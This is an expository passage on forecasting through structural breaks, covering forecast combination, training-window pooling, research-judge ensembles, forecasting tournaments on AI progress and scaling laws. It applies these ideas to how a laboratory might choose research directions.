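A single correction does not help a judge that ranks ideas, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. The laboratory needs a separate correction for each research direction, based on how far recent outcomes in that direction were above or below what the judge predicted. The counterpart of differencing is simpler. It ignores the judge's old estimates of the directions and favours whichever direction has had the best recent results. If the laboratory applies the whole correction, the two methods are equivalent for comparing directions, much as they were for the café. The judge is then still useful for ranking ideas within a direction.

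In the earlier example, ideas from direction A had an average value of 5 and ideas from B had an average value of 4, with a standard deviation of 1, until a break raised B's average to 7. The table shows the value the laboratory gets per idea if it chooses the direction with the higher average over its latest results. The last column uses only results from after the break.

| How the laboratory chooses | Average payoff without a break | Average payoff after B rises to 7 |
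|---|---|---|
| Old judge, always A | 5 | 5 |
| Latest result from each direction | 4.76 | 6.84 |
| Latest four results from each | 4.92 | 7.00 |

With one result from each direction, the laboratory abandons the better direction 24% of the time when nothing has changed. The average loss is 0.24 per idea, compared with a gain of 1.84 after a break, so the rule is worth using if the probability of a break is above about 12%. With four results the threshold falls to about 4%, but the rule reacts more slowly. The laboratory chooses B 36% of the time if only one of B's four results comes from after the break, and 76% of the time if two do.

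A rule that follows the latest gain is especially risky where a few projects produce most of the progress. After the 83% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, the rule would forecast a further fall from 6.7 seconds to about 1.1.

#### Late and missing outcomes

The café's owner learns of each error within a week, but corrections based on two-year citation counts cannot respond to a break for the first 24 months because of label delay. If a direction's advantage lasts less than two years, the correction will arrive after the advantage has ended and will then be wrong.

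A laboratory also gets outcomes only from the directions it tests, so it may drop a direction after one bad result and never learn that the result was bad luck. It could require several results before dropping a direction. It could also spread the 24 randomly chosen tests a year proposed earlier over eight neglected directions, giving each three tests a year. That would be enough to detect a rise as large as B's, but not a small rise, within about a year plus the label delay.

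Moving projects can also change the gains they produce. Hendry warns that a mechanical forecast would keep predicting the same outcome however strongly a government responded to it. Similarly, a rule based on the latest gains would predict the same gains whether the laboratory moved two or two hundred projects into a direction, even if the first twenty used up the best ideas.

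## Forecasting trials: combining models as insurance

Intercept correction and differencing adjust the forecasts of a single model. A forecaster can instead average the forecasts of several models, so that a break in one of them does less damage. Averaging also removes the need to identify the best model. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of work on this approach.

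### The Bates–Granger weights

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts that are each right on average. Let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the variances of their errors, and let $c$ be the covariance, which is positive if the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. The mean squared error of the combined forecast is smallest if the first forecast has a weight of

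$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c}$$

and the second has a weight of $1 - w$. Elliott compares this to choosing a portfolio of investments. A forecast gets more weight if it is accurate, or if its errors have little to do with the other forecast's errors.

Suppose the variances are 1 and 2 and the errors are unrelated, so that $c = 0$. The best weights are two-thirds on the first forecast and one-third on the second, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.67, lower than that of either forecast alone. A plain average has a variance of 0.75, which is nearly as good.

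### Why equal weights often do better

In practice, plain averages often match or beat weights estimated from past errors. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Part of the explanation is that estimated weights are uncertain. In the example above, a forecaster needs about ten past errors from each forecast before estimated weights beat a plain average. If the variances were 1 and 1.2, the forecaster would need about 120. The difficulty grows with the number of forecasts. The European Central Bank's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters has averaged 58 respondents per round (Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*). The best weights for 58 forecasts depend on 1,711 variances and covariances, but ten years of the survey give only 40 errors per respondent.

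Structural breaks make it even harder to estimate good combination weights, because the weights are fitted to a training window. In *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002 draft, published 2004), Hendry and Clements point out that a method gets too much weight if it has done well only because no break has affected it yet.

The café's forecasts are an extreme case. Before the office closed, the owner's model had an error variance of 1, the no-change rule had 1.33, and the covariance of their errors was 1. The formula therefore puts all the weight on the model. The table compares this with equal weights and with a common compromise that ignores covariances and weights each forecast in proportion to $1/\text{MSE}$, where MSE is its recent mean squared error.

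| Weights | Mean squared error before the closure | Long after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Bates–Granger weights from before the closure (all on the model) | 1 | 5 |
| All on the no-change rule | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Half on each | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Recent accuracy (57% on the model before, 21% after) | 1.06 | 1.39 |

Equal weights raised the owner's squared error by 8% in calm weeks but cut it by more than half after the break. The no-change rule would have looked redundant in a test on the calm weeks. Hendry and Clements use this kind of case to argue against dropping robust devices from a pool just because they add nothing in a stable period.

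### When models fail in different directions

Hendry and Clements start from models that leave out different things. Suppose the café's takings depend on office workers and on tourists, and each of two models includes only one of these groups. Leaving out tourists adds 1 to the first model's mean squared error, and leaving out office workers adds 2 to the second's. If the two groups vary independently, averaging the forecasts adds a quarter of their sum, or 0.75. In this setting the average always beats the worse model, which Hendry and Clements call "insurance". It also beats the better model if the larger addition is less than three times the smaller.

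Breaks strengthen the argument for combining models if they hit the models at different times. Suppose tourism collapses one year and the office closes the next, and each event gives one model a bias of 4 and leaves the other unaffected. Each model then has an average squared bias of 8 over the two events. The pooled forecast has a bias of 2 both times, so its average squared bias is 4. It is the best forecast over the two years, although one of the models beats it in each year. A forecaster who switched after the first event to the model it left unaffected would have a bias of 4 in the second.

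The direction of the biases also matters. If two forecasts have biases of +2 and −1, their average has a bias of 0.5. If both have a bias of −2, any weighted average of them also has a bias of −2. Combining models therefore insures only against breaks that the models don't share. When a break in the outcome itself comes after the forecasts are made, Hendry and Clements expect every model to fail, usually in the same direction.

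They simulated both situations. The outcome depended equally on two variables. Each model included only one of them and was fitted to 20 observations. In the simulations with a break, the average of one variable rose by two standard deviations after those observations. A positive average error means the forecasts were too low on average.

| Simulation | Average errors of the two models | Mean squared errors of the two models | Equal weights | Bates–Granger weights |
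|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 and 0 | 1.20 and 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Shift, variables positively correlated | −2.25 and +2.00 | 6.50 and 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Shift, variables negatively correlated | +2.25 and +2.01 | 6.52 and 4.65 | 5.38 | 4.13 |

With a positive correlation, the model that includes the shifting variable overestimates its effect, because that variable partly stands in for the missing one. Its forecasts overshoot while the other model's barely change, so the errors cancel when the forecasts are averaged. With a negative correlation, the first model's estimate of the effect is close to zero, so neither model predicts the rise. An equal-weight average is then less accurate than the better model alone.

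When biases do cancel, correcting each forecast separately may work better than pooling. Hendry and Clements reexamined an example from Bates and Granger's paper, the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965. A straight-line trend had a sum of squared errors of 263 and an exponential trend had 84. Putting 16% of the weight on the straight line reduced the sum to 79, though that weight could only have been chosen in hindsight. Equal weights would have given about 110, far better than the straight line but worse than the exponential. Differencing the exponential model gave 59, lower than any fixed combination of the two original forecasts.

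### Trials on output and inflation

Combining forecasts has done well in large trials. Stock and Watson's *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004) used data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were on average worse than those from a simple model of past growth, but combinations of them often beat that model. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, responded least to each predictor's recent record. Stock and Watson also found, in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, that in the same seven countries a predictor's success in one period seemed unrelated to its usefulness in a later one. If so, past success would have been a poor basis for weighting the forecasts.

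The M4 forecasting competition compared 61 methods on 100,000 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). According to an earlier report, *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark, which was a simple combination. The second-place entry combined eight methods using weights from a machine learning algorithm, so equal weights are not always best. An algorithm that learns from 100,000 series can estimate weights far more precisely than a forecaster with one short record. But the competition measured accuracy over all kinds of series, so it doesn't show how well combinations cope with breaks.

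Tests on the ECB survey were less favourable to elaborate weights. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, found that few weighting schemes beat the plain average for growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of schemes tried, the economists warned against assuming the gains would last. They had been more confident about inflation in their 2010 working paper.

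Hubrich and Skudelny (2016), in *Forecast combination for euro area inflation*, reached a different conclusion with a small set of statistical models and forecasts from 2002 to 2014. Weights based on the previous two years' accuracy tended to beat equal weights. Both findings could be right, because a few weights are easier to estimate than dozens, and the models' relative accuracy changed considerably over the period.

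#### Shared failures in 2008 and 2021

The financial crisis showed the limit of this insurance. In a 2010 article for the ECB's research bulletin, the economist Geoff Kenny compared four ways of combining the survey's growth forecasts, and all of them missed the timing and severity of the collapse. A plain average, like the consensus forecasts that missed so many recessions, can never lie outside the range of the forecasts that go into it. In late 2007 the standard deviation of the individual forecasts was below 0.2 percentage points, and it rose above 0.6 points only in the second quarter of 2009, after most of the damage.

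Two of the riskier strategies did slightly better in mid-2009. One used estimated weights, which can be negative and can therefore push the combined forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts. The other followed whichever forecaster had recently been most accurate. Kenny suggests this worked because many of the others were slow to react. In the calmer years from 2004 to 2008, the same strategy made one-year growth forecasts noticeably worse.

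The survey failed again when inflation surged. Allayioti and colleagues report that inflation was far above the forecasts from 2020 to 2022, and they attribute about 80% of the errors in one-year inflation forecasts to errors in assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates, interest rates and wages. The respondents disagreed relatively little about these assumptions. Dozens of forecasts can therefore fail together because their inputs are similar, even if their models are quite different.

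### Pooling over training windows

Another way to create a pool is to fit one model to training windows of different lengths. After a break, a short window contains mostly relevant data but gives a noisy estimate, while a long window gives a steadier estimate that is biased by data from before the break. In 2007 Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that including some of that older data can improve forecasts, even when the date of the break is known.

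Suppose a series has shifted by $d$, and an analyst estimates the new average from $n$ observations after the break and $p$ before it. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of the estimate is

$$\left(\frac{pd}{n+p}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+p}$$

Using more data from before the break increases the first term, the squared bias, but reduces the second, the variance. The values in the table are for four observations since the break and a noise variance of 1.

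| Training window | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 4 observations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Latest 5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Latest 8 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Latest 20 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 2.61 |
| Average of all four estimates | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

For the smallest shift, including four old observations cuts the error by a quarter, and averaging the four estimates cuts it further. For the largest shift, including any old data increases the error, and the average is worse than the shortest window but much better than the longest. Averaging doesn't require the analyst to know when the break happened.

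In 2011, Pesaran and Andreas Pick found that averaging forecasts across estimation windows gave smaller errors than using a single window for all but the smallest breaks. They also tested the method on weekly returns from 20 share-index futures. Returns are noisy compared with most shifts in their average, and old data are most useful in such cases.

### Pools of research judges

A laboratory could easily train several judges and let them vote. Gong and colleagues found that ensembles of their journal-tier judges improved accuracy in three of eight fields, but they measured accuracy in a stable period, not after a break.

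Voting can make a shared break worse. Suppose three judges err independently and are each right on 76% of pairs, until a relative shift lowers the accuracy of some of them to 40%.

| Judges affected by the shift | One judge picked at random | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 85% |
| One | 64% | 72% |
| Two | 52% | 52% |
| All three | 40% | 35% |

Averaging equally biased forecasts doesn't increase the bias, but a majority vote of judges with reversed preferences is wrong more often than any one of them. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so voting would help less in calm periods, and do less extra harm after a shared break, than the table shows.

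Models with different architectures are likely to fail at the same breaks if they are trained on the same record, because they all learn which ideas succeeded in the same years. Their base models may still contain different knowledge, which may be why Tong and colleagues' citation judges with newer base models held up better on later papers. Adding a newer base model might therefore help a pool of models judge unfamiliar ideas, but it would still learn from the record which ideas used to succeed.

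Judges trained on different periods offer better protection. In the earlier example, an old judge would score direction A above B by 1, while a judge trained only on results from after the break would score B above A by 2. Their average puts B ahead by 0.5, so the laboratory chooses correctly. If the break had put B ahead by only 0.5, the average would still favour A, and each idea would be 0.5 worse than one from B. Averaging scores therefore protects the laboratory from the largest mistakes, whereas a vote between the same two judges would be tied however large the shift.

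This works only if at least one judge has learned from results since the break. If every judge learns from two-year citation counts, none can do so for two years, so there is reason to include some judges trained on faster outcomes, such as benchmark results. But benchmark scores and citations measure different kinds of success, so the judges may disagree even when nothing has changed. The laboratory would need a record of how often they normally disagree before it could treat a rise in disagreement as a possible sign of a break.

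## Evidence on foresight: can shifts in research payoffs be predicted?

If a laboratory could foresee a break, it would not have to wait for its research judges to learn from later results. It would need to know that the break was coming, roughly when, and which research directions would gain.

### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, give six conditions for success:

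1. The break is predictable, which usually means that its causes come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. Forecasters have the information at the forecast origin.
4. Their model uses it.
5. They have a workable way of choosing the model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and the forecasters know how uncertain they are.

Their main example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. An undersea earthquake near Sumatra caused it, and nobody had information that would have predicted the earthquake. Once the wave had started, forecasters could have used physics to predict where and when it would reach land if they had the necessary data. The Pacific had devices to supply such data, but the Indian Ocean did not, so the third condition failed.

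A research judge could fail at the same point. Suppose a chip due next year will make training ten times cheaper and so favour larger training sets over new model designs. The chip's designers know this, but a judge trained on published papers lacks this information. Even if the judge were given a description of the chip, the fourth condition might fail, because its training records may contain no example of how such a price cut changes the ranking of ideas.

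Castle and colleagues add that a shift in an outcome must come from a shift in one of its causes. Forecasters therefore have to predict the shift in the cause, or find a cause that shifts well before the outcome does. They may have to look outside their usual data. For example, past data on incomes and prices gave no sign of the 1984 British law that allowed interest on current accounts and caused the model of M1 to fail.

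The economists concede that they have no clear-cut example of an economic break that was forecast. The yield curve's record of predicting recessions comes closest, but most recessions are temporary, and its 2022 signal was wrong.

A good forecast can also change the outcome. If a driver is warned of a crash and has the brakes repaired, the warning was useful even though the crash never happens. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2005) notes that an accurate forecast of share prices or exchange rates would be a "money machine", and that using it would move the price. Similarly, if every laboratory learned that one research direction was about to become very productive, they might use up its best ideas so quickly that the high returns ended sooner than forecast.

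### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon divide unpredictability into three kinds, which an explanation from the Oxford Martin School illustrates with dice.

Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary chance with known odds. Three sixes in a row should come up on average once in 216 tries, and studying earlier rolls won't improve that prediction. An example in research is which of two training runs will score slightly higher when they differ only in their random starting values.

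Instance unpredictability concerns rare, extreme results from a process that has not changed. Rolling ten sixes in a row happens about once in 60 million tries, so somebody will probably do it if enough people play, but nobody can predict who or when. If the 83% gain in the NanoGPT speedrun was a one-off, it is an example of this. Contestants could have known that very large gains sometimes occur without knowing when the next would come or how large it would be.

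Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the odds change without the forecaster knowing, as when a cheat switches on a magnet under a gambling table. The arrival of the transformer in 2017 changed the odds in this way for anyone choosing between language-processing designs based on how they had performed over the previous five years.

Hendry and Mizon point out that a jump in the changes of a series causes a lasting shift in its level unless something reverses it. A single lucky discovery can therefore start a new regime. Someone who knows that such discoveries occur about once a decade can predict that a break will happen, but not when it will happen or which research direction will gain.

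Whether an event is predictable also depends on the observer. Castle and colleagues give the example of a Maori on the New Zealand shore in October 1769, who could not have foreseen Captain Cook's arrival, while an observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have followed his ship. Similarly, staff at an AI company who see unpublished results may be able to foresee some shifts in research payoffs that outsiders cannot.

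### When the start is a surprise but the course is not

Some breaks cannot be foreseen, but their course can be predicted once they have begun. In *Detecting Volcanic Eruptions in Temperature Reconstructions by Designed Break-Indicator Saturation*, Pretis, Schneider and colleagues studied volcanic eruptions, which cool the northern hemisphere suddenly before it warms again over three or four years. They derived the shape of this temperature dip from a simple physical model. After an eruption, the forecaster estimates the size of the dip from the first year's cooling, then uses the known shape to predict temperatures in the following years.

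They tested the method on 16 large eruptions in temperatures simulated by a climate model.

| Method | Typical error one year ahead |
|---|---|
| One-lag model that ignores the eruption | 0.71°C |
| Differenced version of that model | 0.66°C |
| One-lag model with the known shape | 0.51°C |

Using the known shape improved forecasts much more than differencing did, but it made them worse when an eruption had little effect on temperature, as in the simulated eruption of 1783. Real temperature records would also be noisier than the simulated ones.

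The advantage depends on knowing the shape of the break well. In simulations by Castle and colleagues, a break raised the average of a series by four standard deviations at first and eventually by twenty. One of their models included the variable that caused the rise but had to estimate its effect from the few observations since the break. Intercept correction, which needs no knowledge of the cause, forecast better for the first few periods.

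No physical law fixes the shape of a break in research. New methods often spread slowly, then quickly, then level off, but the early part of that curve doesn't show where it will end. A method that goes from 2% of a field's papers to 6% in half a year could go on to reach 80%, like the transformer, or peak at 8% and decline, like capsule networks.

### What a partial forecast is worth

Knowing which direction will gain is useful even without a date. In the earlier example, ideas from direction A pay 5 on average and ideas from direction B pay 4, until a break raises B to 7. If $p$ is the probability that the break has already happened, the laboratory should choose B when

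$$7p + 4(1-p) > 5$$

which means when $p$ is above one third. It can switch before it is confident that anything has changed.

If the laboratory knows the date but not the direction, it can test a few ideas from every direction just after that date, which shortens the wait for evidence. If it knows only that a break will come within five years, it can do little more than continue its monitoring and its random tests of rejected ideas.

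### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting tournaments record predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks and related near-term trends. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

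Language models did much better than either group had predicted on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated progress by more. The errors on the three benchmarks aren't independent, because a better language model tends to improve on all of them. They also concern only the pace of progress, so a forecaster could have predicted every score correctly without knowing which kind of research would produce it.

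The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members repeatedly. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions between August 18 and September 15, 2025. One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

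The event came early, although the fact that it happened doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months. One early success can't establish a bias, though it points in the same direction as the errors of 2022.

Forecasters also disagree widely around the median. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems by 2030, although the median forecast was low. Some members of the panel may well turn out to be right, but a laboratory would have to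 identify them beforehand from a short record that may cover only one regime.

Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, so scoring them will take years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which includes near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon. That wave also repeats a question from the first, which shows how far the members have changed their minds in a year.

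### Models that predict research directions

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether we can predict which research directions will gain. The researchers sorted 98,000 AI papers into 202 topics and used papers from October 2023 to September 2024 to predict how each topic's share of papers would change over the following year.

| Method | $R^2$ | Correlation with the actual change |
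|---|---|---|
| Extend each topic's past trend in a straight line | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Favour topics whose authors have strong citation records | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Favour topics whose papers have many citations | −2.37 | 0.61 |

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than predicting the actual average change for every topic. The best method left 83% of the variation unexplained. The citation method got the sizes of the changes badly wrong, but its forecasts had the highest correlation with the actual changes, which is more encouraging for a laboratory that only needs to rank directions. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods, so better ones may exist. But a topic's share of papers measures popularity, and a topic can keep attracting researchers after its payoffs have started to fall.

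The researchers also asked language models to write the title and abstract of a future paper, given the earlier papers that most influenced it. GPT-5 scored 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real paper, and a version that could search the earlier literature scored 5.9. Submitting one of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random, scored 4.3. When the researchers used GPT-5 to simulate a whole year of papers, the results were less varied than the real ones and became increasingly similar to each other. Ai2, the institute where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary *PreScience* (2026) that highly cited papers were the hardest to predict in a separate test of citation forecasts.

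Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested forecasts of specific ideas with IdeaForecastBench. For each of 52 machine learning topics and 12 monthly cut-off dates, a model read earlier papers and proposed five ideas. Another language model then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched them. The most successful approach first condensed up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph.

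| Model, using the condensed paragraph | At least one idea matched | Share of the five ideas matched | Breadth of ideas (0–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 55% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 17% | Not rated |

When GPT-4.1 worked directly from up to 20 recent abstracts instead, at least one idea matched in only 49% of cases.

Vague forecasts may explain much of Qwen2.5's success. Among the forecasts that Li and colleagues rated for breadth, 41% of the broadest matched a later paper, compared with 21% of the narrowest. They could not determine how much of the gap between models was due to breadth. Judging matches is also subjective, and in an earlier study, eight people who did so agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

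The short horizon makes the task even easier. Authors must already have been working on many of the papers that appeared within four months, so a model could do well by describing research under way. None of the methods resubmitted recent papers as forecasts, a comparison that would have shown how much of the score came from continuity between recent and new work.

#### Whether and when an advance will happen

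Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 advances in eight sciences. GPT-5.4 did best at choosing which of four approaches would achieve a stated goal, and was right 79% of the time. This task resembles the work of research judges that compare given ideas. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with the approach that succeeded.

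The models did little better than guessing when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. But GPT-5.4 did almost as badly on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, so having to predict the future can't be the only difficulty. Many of the false cases were altered versions of real findings, and spotting an altered detail is a different skill from predicting which research programmes will fail.

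All six models also dated advances too late, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months on average and GPT-4o by three years. Part of this error arises because the researchers included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose that, at the start of 2024, an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. A sensible forecast is the midpoint, the start of 2029. If the test includes only advances that came by March 2026, their average date is early 2025, and that forecast looks almost four years late.

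### Scaling laws as foresight

Wu and colleagues mention scaling laws as a case where researchers turned past regularities into expectations about the future. In early 2020, a team at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss fell smoothly as the computing power used to train it grew, approximately as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computing power. Ten times as much computing reduced the loss by about 11%. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, while many researchers still doubted that size alone would achieve much. Over the next few years most of the field came round to scale.

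The theory of breaks helps to explain why this was possible. Rapid growth in training compute, which caused the change, had begun around 2010 and was visible for years before its full effects. Small experiments provided the relevant information, and researchers used the scaling law to turn it into a forecast. The law held steady while the ranking of research directions changed.

An invented example shows how a steady law can predict a relative shift. Suppose method A has a loss of $4C^{-0.05}$ and method B has a loss of $5C^{-0.08}$, with computing measured in multiples of today's smallest experiment. A wins every test up to $C = 100$. But B improves faster, and the two are equal when

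$$C^{0.03} = \frac{5}{4}$$

or at about 1,700 times the smallest experiment. A research judge trained on the test results so far would prefer A, while someone who had plotted both lines would know that B was going to overtake it.

The date is much less certain than the direction. If B's exponent is really 0.07, the crossing moves from 1,700 to about 70,000. With computing doubling every six months, an error of 0.01 in the exponent delays the crossing by 2.7 years.

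Scaling laws have also been a poor guide to the details. The 2020 results correctly predicted that greater scale would improve performance, but they implied that a tenfold increase in computing should go mostly towards making the model about five times as large. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the model should be only about three times as large, with much more of the computing used for extra training data.

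A forecast of loss also does not show what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also concludes from the 2026 loss data that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A laboratory relying only on the pretraining law would have had no reason to expect progress from those sources.

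#### The predictions people forget

People remember the researchers who bet on scale because the bet succeeded. Other confident predictions about AI failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme built around logic programming and specialised parallel computers, but neither became the basis of later AI.

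Suppose 40 groups each back a different direction with complete confidence, and each has a 5% chance of being right. If their chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, and any group that does will look as if it had foreseen the outcome. We would need to know how many such groups there were to judge whether confidence predicts success, and a history written around the winners leaves most of them out.

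The success of scaling was more than a single lucky bet, because its supporters made numerical predictions that they could check each time they trained a larger model. Simon's prediction could not be tested in stages like this. The scaling predictions are good evidence that researchers can foresee the effects of a smooth, measured trend, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee a method nobody has tried.

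### A forecast for 2027

In the November 2026 post that released OpenAI's loss data, Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. The forecast specifies an event, an earliest date and a field of research, and Pachocki can see results that outsiders can't. But "could conceivably" makes it almost impossible to refute, because the statement would still be true if no avalanche came in 2027. A probability could be scored. With a forecast of 30%, for example, the squared error would be 0.49 if the avalanche came and 0.09 if it didn't.

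Someone would also have to define an avalanche. If OpenAI's best model had a loss near 0.61 in November 2027, that would mean only that the pace of 2026 had continued. A much lower figure could come from better methods or from a bigger training run. A better measure would be the amount of computing needed to match GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on the same text. If that amount fell far faster in 2027 than in 2026, better methods would be the likely reason.

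Even a correct forecast would be of limited help to a research judge. Pretraining includes work on data, model design and training algorithms, and an avalanche could raise the payoff of one of these and lower the payoff of the others. A laboratory would know to expect more from pretraining as a whole, but it would still have to find out which pretraining ideas to test.
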